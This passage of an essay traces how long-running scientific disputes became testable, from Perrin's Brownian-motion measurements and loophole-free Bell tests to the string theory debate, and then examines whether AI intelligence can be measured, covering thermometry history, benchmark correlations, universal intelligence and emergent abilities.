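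Einstein worked out an example for a grain one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across in water at 17 °C. He took *N* to be 6 × 10²³ and the viscosity to be 1.35 × 10⁻³ in modern units. With *R* = 8.31, *T* = 290 and *a* = 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ metres, *D* comes to about 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ square metres per second. Over 60 seconds 2*Dt* is 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres, and its square root is about six micrometres. (His figure for the viscosity was rather high for that temperature. The correct one gives nearly seven.)

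So in a minute the grain should typically wander about six times its own width, which anyone with a good microscope could check. If matter were continuous, there would be no smallest pieces to count, *N* would in effect be infinite, and *D* would be zero. Haw explains that classical thermodynamics likewise predicted no pressure from suspended grains. He thinks Einstein knew how much a confirmation or a refutation would matter.

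### Perrin's measurements

In an early test in 1908, Victor Henri attached a film camera to a microscope and recorded latex particles in a liquid. Their displacement grew with time roughly as Einstein had predicted, but its size didn't match his prediction. As with the orbit of Uranus, the fault could lie in the theory or in an auxiliary assumption. Henri suspected Stokes's law, which physicists had established for much larger spheres. Aimé Cotton suspected the bright light that filming required. Haw writes that the reason for the mismatch is still unclear. In the same year, Perrin's student Chaudesaigues tested Einstein's formula and found excellent agreement, according to the Einstein Papers Project.

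Perrin checked the auxiliary assumptions separately. He used gamboge, a resin pigment that forms tiny spheres in water. The formula requires grains of known size, so he sorted them in a centrifuge. His most careful sorting took several months of daily work and reduced a kilogram of gamboge to a few tenths of a gram of nearly equal grains. He measured their radius in three ways: from photographs of grains in a row, from a count of the grains in a known volume, and from the speed at which they sank. The last method relies on Stokes's law. For his best samples all three methods agreed to within one per cent, so the law held for these grains too.

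Perrin's first experiments did not require tracking moving grains. Air thins with altitude because gravity pulls the molecules down while their motion spreads them out. In oxygen at 0 °C, the density halves every five kilometres. If grains behave like large molecules, they should thin out with height in the same way. Perrin counted them at different depths, and in the emulsion he measured most carefully, their number halved every six micrometres. Five kilometres is roughly 800 million times that distance, so a grain, after allowing for its buoyancy, weighs roughly 800 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. He could work out the weight of a grain, which gave him the weight of the molecule and so Avogadro's number.

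Perrin and his students then measured displacements directly. They varied the size of the grains by a factor of 70,000 and the viscosity of the liquid by a factor of 125, and got values of *N* between 55 × 10²² and 72 × 10²². They also measured how fast the grains rotate. Einstein had not thought this possible, and told Perrin in a 1909 letter that he had considered his formula for the rotation "only a pretty trifle". To track the rotation, Perrin made spheres of another resin, 13 micrometres across, and used small cavities inside them as marks.

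By 1926 he could compare these results with values from quite different parts of physics:

| What people measured | Avogadro's number, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases (rough estimates from the nineteenth century) | 40 to 120 |
| How grains thin out with height | 68 |
| How far grains wander | 64 |
| How fast grains rotate | 65 |
| Blueness of the sky | 65 |
| Electric charge on specks of dust | 61 |
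| Radioactivity | 62 to 70 |

The modern value is 60.2, so Perrin's results were somewhat high, but the agreement between different methods mattered more than the exact value. If molecules did not exist, there would be no reason for the colour of the sky and the motion of resin grains in water to give nearly the same number.

Ostwald wrote in a new edition of his chemistry textbook, "I am now convinced that we have recently become possessed of experimental evidence" for the grained nature of matter. *Einstein's Miraculous Year* (2013) dates his change of mind to 1908, although *Albert Einstein*, an essay on Einstein's 1905 work that quotes the passage, places the new edition about ten years later. Einstein later recalled that the evidence had convinced both Ostwald and Mach, but according to *Einstein's Miraculous Year*, Mach accepted atoms at first and then returned to his doubts for good.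 Physicists still considered the matter settled. Carl Wilhelm Oseen (1926), in his *Award ceremony speech* for the Nobel committee, said the aim of Perrin's research had been to end the long struggle over whether molecules really exist.

Philosophers still argue about how much Perrin proved. Chen and Hricko argue in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality* that he established only that matter consists of separate particles, since he could count how many there are in a given amount. In their view, he did not confirm Einstein's theory or the kinetic theory of gases, because he used both to get the count. Even on this narrow reading, Perrin answered the question that Ostwald had said no experiment could answer.

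### Einstein against Bohr

Einstein was on the losing side of the second dispute. Quantum mechanics, developed in the 1920s, usually gives only the probability of each result of a measurement. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr considered this description complete, but Einstein thought it left something out. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published an argument for this view, which David Bohm later restated in terms of spin, a property of particles such as electrons. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction always gives one of two results, written as +1 and −1. Physicists can prepare two electrons in a joint state, called an entangled state, in which measurements along the same direction always give opposite results, however far apart the electrons are.

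If we measure one electron and get +1, we know at once that the other will give −1. Einstein and his colleagues reasoned that nothing done in one place can instantly change anything in another, so the distant electron must have had that value all along. They concluded that quantum mechanics, which contains no such value, must be incomplete. On this view the electrons resemble a pair of gloves in two boxes. Someone who finds the left glove in one box learns that the other box holds the right one, but does not change it.

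Bohr replied in the same year that a property of this kind has meaning only for a particular experimental setup. The choice of what to measure on the near particle determines which predictions we can make about the far one, even though no force passes between them. He saw no reason to add unmeasured values to the theory.

The two men agreed on the equations and the result of every experiment anyone had proposed, so many physicists regarded their quarrel as philosophy. In a 1954 letter, Wolfgang Pauli compared Einstein's questions to the old question of how many angels can sit on the point of a needle.

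### A limit that gloves must obey

John Bell, a physicist from Northern Ireland, proved in 1964 that the two views lead to different predictions. The predictions differ only when experimenters measure the two particles along different directions. In 1969, John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published a version of Bell's result suited to real experiments, which physicists call the CHSH inequality after their initials.

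In the experiment, two stations, A and B, each receive one particle of a pair. Each station has two settings, 0 and 1, for the direction of measurement, and each measurement gives +1 or −1. *A*₀ is the result that the particle at A would give under setting 0, and *A*₁ is the result under setting 1. *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the corresponding results at B.

This notation already contains two assumptions. One is realism, that all four values exist for every pair even though the experimenters can read only one at each station. The other is locality, that the value of *A*₀ does not depend on the setting at B, because no influence travels faster than light. For each pair, we can then combine the four values:

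*s* = *A*₀*B*₀ + *A*₀*B*₁ + *A*₁*B*₀ − *A*₁*B*₁ = *A*₀(*B*₀ + *B*₁) + *A*₁(*B*₀ − *B*₁)

*B*₀ and *B*₁ are either equal, which makes the second bracket zero, or opposite, which makes the first bracket zero. The other bracket is then +2 or −2. Multiplying it by *A*₀ or *A*₁ can only change its sign, so *s* is always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't be below −2 or above +2.

Nobody can measure *s* for a single pair, because that would take both settings at once. But if the experimenters choose the settings at random, the pairs that they measure under each combination are a fair sample of all the pairs. They can then estimate the average of each product separately. If *E*₀₁, for example, is the average product with setting 0 at A and setting 1 at B, it follows that

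*S* = *E*₀₀ + *E*₀₁ + *E*₁₀ − *E*₁₁ lies between −2 and 2, or |*S*| ≤ 2.

The limit also holds if the particles carry only tendencies instead of fixed answers, because a mix of cases that each give +2 or −2 must average between −2 and +2.

In quantum mechanics, the average product for the entangled electrons is −cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the two directions of measurement. Suppose the directions at A are 0° for setting 0 and 90° for setting 1, and those at B are 225° and 135°. Three of the four combinations are then 135° apart, and −cos 135° is about 0.707. The fourth, with setting 1 at both stations, is 45° apart and gives −0.707. *S* subtracts that last term, so

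*S* = 4 × 0.707 = 2√2, or about 2.83.

The Russian-Israeli mathematician Boris Tsirelson later proved that quantum mechanics allows nothing higher.

The same result can be described as a game. A pair of particles wins if its two measurements match, except when both settings are 1, when it wins if they differ. Particles that obey locality and realism can win at most 75 per cent of the time in the long run. According to quantum mechanics, entangled particles can win about 85 per cent of the time.

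### Closing the loopholes

Stuart Freedman and Clauser ran the first such test at Berkeley in 1972, using pairs of photons (particles of light) from calcium atoms. Clauser hoped quantum mechanics would fail the test. They measured polarization, which plays the same part for photons as spin does for electrons. Their version of the inequality said that a certain combination of counting rates could not exceed 0.25 in any local realist theory. They found 0.300, with an uncertainty of 0.008.

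A defender of Einstein could still raise two objections. Most of the photons escaped the detectors, so the ones Freedman and Clauser counted might have been an unrepresentative sample, a problem known as the detection loophole. The settings also stayed fixed for long periods, so the two stations could in principle have exchanged signals at or below the speed of light, which is the locality loophole. In Paris in 1982, Alain Aspect, Jean Dalibard and Gérard Roger addressed the locality loophole with switches that changed the photons' paths about every ten billionths of a second, while light would have taken about forty billionths to travel between the stations. They still found a clear violation of Bell's inequality. But the switches followed a regular rhythm, which a critic could call predictable, and most photons still went undetected. Later teams used fast random number generators or more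 efficient detection, but for years no experiment closed both loopholes at once.

*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports a Bell test in Delft that used single electrons in two diamonds, 1,280 metres apart on the university campus. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the two photons travelled along optical fibres to a third laboratory roughly midway between the diamonds. The team counted a trial only if detectors there registered the photons in a pattern showing that the electrons were entangled. The choice of trials therefore did not depend on the measurement results, and every counted trial gave a result at both ends, which closed the detection loophole.

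Light needs 4.27 millionths of a second to cover 1,280 metres. Each station generated a random setting and finished reading its electron within that time, so no signal travelling at the speed of light or slower could have carried one station's setting to the other before the reading was done. Entanglement succeeded only about six times in every billion attempts. The team obtained 245 trials in 220 hours of measurement, and *S* was 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. In terms of the game, 196 of the 245 trials were wins, or 80 per cent. The limit of 75 per cent would have given about 184.

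Hensen and colleagues calculated that a local realist theory would produce a violation at least as large as these twelve extra wins with a probability of at most 3.9 per cent, even if the devices could remember earlier trials and adapt to them. That is modest evidence by the standards of physics. *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018) also describes tests by Marissa Giustina's team and Lynden Shalm's team, which closed the main loopholes with photons in the same year as Hensen's test. They collected far more data, and their results were far less likely to arise by chance. *Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality* (2020) also lists a second run in Delft and another test with entangled atoms.

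The Delft team acknowledged that two assumptions remain. The random settings must be independent of whatever the particles carry, and each result must be final once the equipment has recorded it. If some event long before the experiment fixed both the particles' properties and the "random" choices, the derivation would fail. No experiment can fully exclude such an event, because nobody can prove when a random number came into existence. The team's data could only exclude theories in which the event happened up to 690 billionths of a second before they recorded the number. Although no observation has shown it to be false, few physicists take this possibility seriously, because it would undermine every experiment that relies on random choice, including drug trials.

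The result also leaves open which assumption to give up. In Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, particles have definite positions but influence one another instantly across space. Bohr's followers keep locality in some sense and deny that unmeasured quantities have definite values. The local theory with definite values that Einstein hoped for is ruled out unless one of the remaining assumptions fails. He could still be right that quantum mechanics is incomplete, but in a way he would have disliked, for example if a nonlocal theory like Bohm's is correct.

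### What had to be in place

In both disputes, physicists needed a quantity on which the rival views differed, a derivation of what each view predicted for it, and an instrument that could measure it. For atoms, the quantity was how far a grain wanders, which would be zero if matter were continuous and, in Einstein's example, about six micrometres in one minute if matter were made of atoms. For Einstein and Bohr, it was *S*, which is at most 2 on Einstein's view and can reach 2.83 on Bohr's.

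The obstacle to testing differed between disputes. Brown had an adequate microscope in 1827, but nobody derived what to look for until 78 years later, and Perrin then had to make grains of a known size. Bell's derivation came eight years before the first measurement, and physicists took another 43 years to build apparatus that could answer the main objections. Those objections concerned auxiliary assumptions, which physicists tested or removed one at a time, much as Perrin had done with Stokes's law.

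Testing whether nature is local and realist required both a proof and an experiment. Bell's theorem shows that a particular combination of measured correlations cannot exceed 2 in any local realist theory, including theories that nobody has thought of yet. The theorem could not establish whether nature obeys that limit, but it let experimenters investigate a philosophical disagreement by measuring a number. Without it, Freedman and Clauser would have had no reason to compare photons at those particular angles, and a good match with quantum mechanics would not have ruled out Einstein's view.

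Ostwald predicted that nobody could ever verify atomism, and he was proved wrong in little more than ten years. Anyone who says today that a dispute about AI can never be tested is making the same kind of prediction. But the disputes over atomism and quantum mechanics are famous because they were eventually tested, so they don't show that most untestable disputes become testable if people wait. They do suggest that asking what the two sides expect to see differently is more useful than asking whether their dispute is scientific. LeCun and Yampolskiy are in some ways in the position of Einstein and Bohr before Bell, since they agree about present systems and disagree about what lies beyond them.

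### String theory

String theorists have been waiting much longer than Bell did for a measurement. Hoping to unite gravity with the other forces, they propose that all particles are tiny vibrating strings in a space with more than three dimensions. The mathematics has produced new results in geometry, but the extra dimensions are curled up so tightly that no foreseeable particle collider could reveal them. On the usual estimate, probing that scale directly would take about a million billion times the energy of collisions at CERN.

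In *Defend the integrity of physics* (*Nature*, 2014), the mathematician George Ellis and the astrophysicist Joe Silk protested that some physicists had begun to excuse theories from testing if they are elegant and explain a lot. One of their examples is supersymmetry, an idea central to string theory, which holds that every known kind of particle has an undiscovered partner. The collider at CERN has found no partners, but a defender can always say that they are too heavy for it to produce, much as Vulcan's supporters could explain away the failure to find it. Ellis and Silk make the same complaint about the multiverse, the hypothesis that there are countless other universes with other laws. It can explain any value of a physical constant, because every value occurs in some universe.

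They also list attractive ideas that turned out to be wrong, including Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices and the SU(5) scheme for unifying three of the fundamental forces. They conclude that only a testable theory should be called science. That standard would exclude most of the leading theories of the previous 40 years, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science*. They also say that a theory's supporters should state what evidence would make them abandon it, and suggest that journals could file speculative work under mathematics.

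In a blog post, *Physics is not in danger of abandoning empiricism*, a former doctoral student of Silk's denied that there was any such threat. Richard Dawid, a physicist who became a philosopher, gives a fuller answer. He argues that physicists already judge how far to trust a theory before they can test it, and that they can do this well or badly. Their long and finally successful search for the Higgs boson is an example. He does not propose that such judgments replace experiments.

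Dawid relies partly on the fact that nobody has found a good alternative to string theory despite a long search. With Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, he turned this into a theorem about probability. If few theories can fit what we already know, people are more likely to search and find no rival, and the one theory they have is more likely to be right. So, under certain assumptions, a failed search should raise our confidence in that theory:

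P(theory is right | no rival found) > P(theory is right)

The theorem does not give the size of the increase. If the problem is very hard, people would fail to find rival theories even if thousands existed, and the increase would be tiny. Dawid appeals to the record of particle physics, where theories that seemed to have no alternative have often passed their tests later. Ellis and Silk reply that this changes the standard a theory must meet, and that we cannot know there are no alternatives just because we have not found any. Physicists could also expect to test the theories in Dawid's record within a few decades, so it is doubtful how much we can infer from them about a theory without that prospect.

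Ellis and Silk's argument is weaker when they require a theory to be testable before it counts as science. They accept that some parts of string theory can be tested in principle, which is all that Popper's criterion requires, so their real objection is that nobody can carry out the decisive tests. Ostwald made the same objection to atoms. But even in 1895 the atomists could estimate how many molecules there were in two grams of hydrogen, and somebody with a better method could correct the estimate. String theorists have no comparable agreed number for an experimenter to correct, because the theory comes in an enormous number of versions that imply different particles and forces. They would need to derive more definite predictions as well as have a bigger accelerator.

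## Must intelligence be defined and measured first?

A critic can object that no experiment will test a claim about machines becoming more intelligent until somebody has defined intelligence and found a way to measure it. People who forecast superintelligence have no agreed quantity like the distance Perrin's grains moved. His opponents could dispute what the grains showed, but everyone agreed on what it meant for a grain to move six micrometres.

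Psychologists faced this objection a century ago. Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, a 1923 article for the *New Republic*, replied that a rigorous discussion has to start from a narrow definition: "Intelligence is what the tests test." This gave him something stable to discuss, because people's scores barely change when they repeat a test, and another test ranks them in roughly the same order. But the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) had already warned in the same magazine, in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, that numbers make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a foot rule. People have learned to isolate length in anything from a heap of bricks to a chlorine molecule, but he thought nobody had done that for intelligence.

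*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. One psychologist called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", which ranks a child who learns quickly above a knowledgeable adult, while the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems, which ranks the adult higher. Legg and Hutter think many of the definitions have the same meaning in different words, and they condense them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They admit that nobody can show objectively that one definition is correct.

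A more serious objection is that intelligence may not be a quantity. The blog Notes from the Circus makes this case, drawing on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell. Amounts of a quantity can be added, as two one-metre lengths make two metres. Michell thought researchers must find out whether an attribute has this structure before trying to measure it, and that psychologists had built tests without doing so. An IQ score only gives a person's position relative to the average of a group, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. The Mohs scale similarly ranks minerals by hardness, but its steps are unequal. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

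The standard reply comes from Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, now called *g*. But in 2006 Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed with a mathematical model that the same pattern appears if separate abilities help one another develop, as when reading well helps a child learn arithmetic faster. The correlations are therefore compatible with either a single general factor or separate abilities that strengthen one another.

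How much this matters depends on the claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. That claim makes sense only if intelligence is measured on a scale where equal steps are equal amounts. A forecast that machines will complete most of the freelance projects in a collection such as the Remote Labor Index needs no such scale.

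### Thermometers before a theory of heat

People measured temperature long before they could say what it was. According to *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, Galileo measured it in 1592 with a calibrated tube in which contracting air drew up water, and Daniel Fahrenheit invented the mercury thermometer about a century later. Physicists firmly established the conservation of energy only after 1850. The philosopher Hasok Chang wrote about this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

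Instrument makers marked where the liquid in a thermometer stood in freezing and in boiling water, then divided the distance between the marks into equal parts. But the boiling point was hard to fix. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776 because the boiling points marked on the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually got a steadier mark from steam at standard pressure.

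Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 °C but gave different readings in between. In an example from NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book, a mercury thermometer reads 50 °C when an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one 26. To find out which is right, somebody would have to know how each liquid expands as the temperature rises, and to learn that, they would need a thermometer they already trusted.

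De Luc tried to escape this circle by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he assumed would end up halfway between the two temperatures. The mixture should therefore have read 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. His reasoning depended on the assumption that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could check it without a reliable thermometer.

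In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one kind agreed among themselves when he varied how he made them, without trying to show that any of them was right. He reasoned that a real property has only one value in a given situation, so a kind of instrument that gives several can't be a good measure of it. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, mercury thermometers read 354.0 in ordinary glass and 360.5 in crystal. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, so Regnault chose air. This didn't prove that air was right, since another gas might have been just as consistent with itself and still disagreed with air. He also used a mercury thermometer to correct for the air in his instrument's connecting tubes, which was acceptable because they held so little air that an error there hardly mattered.

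William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined a scale that does not depend on any particular substance. In its revised form, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at the higher one to the heat that it gives out at the lower one:

*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour, and physicists used the results to correct gas thermometers. Thomson and Joule had to use the imperfect thermometers they already had, but a small error in the thermometer caused a much smaller error in the correction, and they could use the corrected readings to calculate a better correction.

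Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. The NYU notes compare it to Newton's method for solving equations. To find the square root of 2, we can start with a guess of 1.5, divide 2 by the guess, and average the result with the guess. This gives 1.4167. A second round gives 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. The first guess was wrong, but it was good enough to lead to a better one. For some equations and starting points, Newton's method never converges on a solution, and repeated correction in science isn't guaranteed to succeed either.

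### Whether AI tests agree

The history of temperature shows that people can begin measuring without a definition. It also suggests judging AI tests by whether they agree with one another.

To some extent, language models that score well on one test also score well on others, as Spearman found with people. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between two tests was 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

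Other results fit a single factor less well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports one factor that explains 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, but also a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge. An earlier study reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) divided ability into comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single number that predicts its scores well. It also mentions an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, "Claudiness", meaning the strong coding and weak vision and mathematics common in Anthropic's Claude models.

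By Regnault's standard this is poor agreement. With a correlation of 0.73, the scores on one test account for only about half of the variation on another, because 0.73² is 0.53. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different numbers but agreed about which of two baths was hotter, whereas two AI benchmarks may disagree about which of two models is better. The correlations may also overstate how well the tests agree, because almost any two tests will be correlated in a sample that mixes small old models with large new ones, just as height and vocabulary are correlated in a school with pupils of all ages. *One Capability or Many?* cites a finding that nearly half of sixty benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the test to tell them apart.

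A closer equivalent of Regnault's experiment would be to write several versions of one test, with new questions of the same kind, and see whether each model gets the same score on all versions. Even then, intelligence may never have a scale like Kelvin's. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* contrasts temperature, whose meaning people can standardize, with quality of life, whose meaning they cannot. Intelligence may be more like quality of life, since people disagree about which achievements count.

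### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to start at the other end, with a definition as exact as Kelvin's. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned their informal definition into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*μ*,*π*)

- *π* is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
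- *V*(*μ*,*π*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, which is at most 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
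- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because it does well in only one complicated environment. A simple program that remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers for *k* = 1 to 4, and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter think intelligent agents should expect 10 and that a measure should reward them for it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments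 but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can calculate *K* for every string of symbols. If one could, we could write another program that goes through all possible strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits. That program might be only a few million bits long, so the complexity of the string it prints would be at most a few million bits, which is a contradiction. People can show that a string is simple by finding a short program for it, but there is no general way to prove that no shorter program exists. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the formula into a practical test and said this was not straightforward.

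The choice of reference machine causes a worse problem. Switching machines changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for very long strings, but a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one particular policy, such as doing nothing, and never pays any reward again once the agent deviates. On a suitably contrived machine, this environment has such a short program that it dominates the sum. Doing nothing then scores close to the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original machine, scores close to the minimum.

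Switching reference machines can reverse the order of two agents, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two baths is hotter. Leike and Hutter, one of whom helped invent the measure, say that researchers have looked for a natural machine for a long time and that no answer is in sight, so a defender of the measure cannot easily dismiss the machines that cause reversals as unnatural ones that nobody would choose. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments of at most 100 bits determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex.

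### Zenil's test

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his team have used the same mathematics to test chatbots. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), an interview about the study, he describes a superintelligence as a system that flawlessly picks out the key features of data and predicts whatever is not random. He sees compression as the mark of intelligence because scientists take observations that look random, such as the positions of the planets, and find a short set of rules that produces them. In the test, models therefore have to find such rules, continue and generate short sequences, and solve inverse problems by working back from a result to the process that produced it. Zenil wanted a test that does not take human performance as its standard.

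Zenil's team tested leading models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and found that some newer versions did worse than their predecessors. He attributes this to developers tuning their models to do well on tests built around human abilities. But he also told Nautilus that researchers who expect general intelligence to come from pattern matching and more data are more right than he had believed. He thinks language models compress a model of the world and can do some basic abstract reasoning. He partly credits attached programs that work by formal rules for the models' recent mathematical proofs.

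Since *K* can't be calculated, any test of this kind has to estimate it. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, ran a large number of very small idealized computers and counted how often each string came out. They relied on a theorem that a string's complexity equals −log₂ *m*, plus or minus a bounded amount, where *m* is the probability that a random program prints the string. A string that appears once in a thousand runs would then have a complexity of about 10 bits. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) objects that the bounded amount may be large, while the complexities in such experiments are below about 20 bits, so it could exceed them. Soler-Toscano and colleagues had found that their estimates agreed with another measure, the number of instructions in the machines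 that print each string. If the new test scores short sequences with the same estimates, the objection applies to it too.

The definition of superintelligence is also very demanding. If flawless abstraction means always finding the shortest program, no computer can achieve it, for the reason given above, and failing the test is little evidence of whether machines will surpass people. The decline in scores is harder to interpret, because the same interview opens with an amateur, Liam Price, who used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that had been open for 60 years. The newer models may have lost an ability that other tests overlook, or the new test may measure something that matters little for such work. Regnault would have wanted to see the same decline on a second test, built differently.

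### Sudden abilities

The choice of measure can also create a finding. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-step problem only if all ten steps are right. If its errors are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
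| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The values in the middle column barely change until accuracy per step reaches about 0.8, then rise sharply, while those in the last column improve steadily.

This arithmetic mattered in a dispute over whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right until they had 13 billion weights, and then did much better. On a test of word meanings in context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, beat chance. Scaling laws describe a smooth fall in loss, but these jumps worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

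Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. When they scored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong digits instead of wholly correct answers, the jump disappeared. When they used more test questions, even the small models got some answers fully right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. Their formula assumes that errors are independent, which they concede is false, but the results roughly followed it.

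Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models while the usual scores stayed flat, but they pointed out that this did not let anyone predict at what size the scores would start to rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to one of the smoother measures, the probability that a model gives to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. A model can raise that probability without getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. The paper also reports that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the training loss falls below a threshold, even with a continuous score. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists tasks that still show jumps after a change of measure, including a form of arithmetic and translation from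 the phonetic alphabet.

Later experiments examined the role of chance. Researchers usually train one network of each size, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies that differed only in their random starting points. On an addition task, some copies did well and the rest did badly, so with only one network per size, improvement could look smooth or sudden by luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten copies at each of five sizes through training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny and then rose sharply, at a different time in each copy and on average earlier in larger ones.

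They also traced the jump to the network learning new attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When they copied these patterns into a version of the network saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared. This is good evidence of a sudden change inside the network, which no choice of score could produce. But their networks had at most 410 million weights, far fewer than the models in Wei's examples, and the jumps happened during training, not between model sizes.

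In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of new abilities as contested. The evidence now indicates that scoring produced some of the famous jumps but not others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, recommends that anyone who claims a sudden ability first try a continuous score, vary the prompts and look for changes inside the model that precede the jump.

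Even when a smooth measure shows gradual improvement, the jump still matters to someone who needs all ten steps right, because a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has different uses from one that succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Forecasters can calculate when the jump will come if they know the accuracy per step, but for most real tasks nobody knows how many steps there are or how much the errors depend on one another.

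## Can the machine come before the theory?

Engineers often build a working machine before anyone can explain it. The steam engine is the classic example. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth in Devon, built an engine near Dudley to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Newcomen had some science to draw on. Experimenters had shown in the previous century that air has weight, and the French physicist Denis Papin had described a similar small steam cylinder in 1690, though it is unclear whether Newcomen knew of it. But nobody had a theory of how heat produces work until more than a century after Newcomen built his engine.

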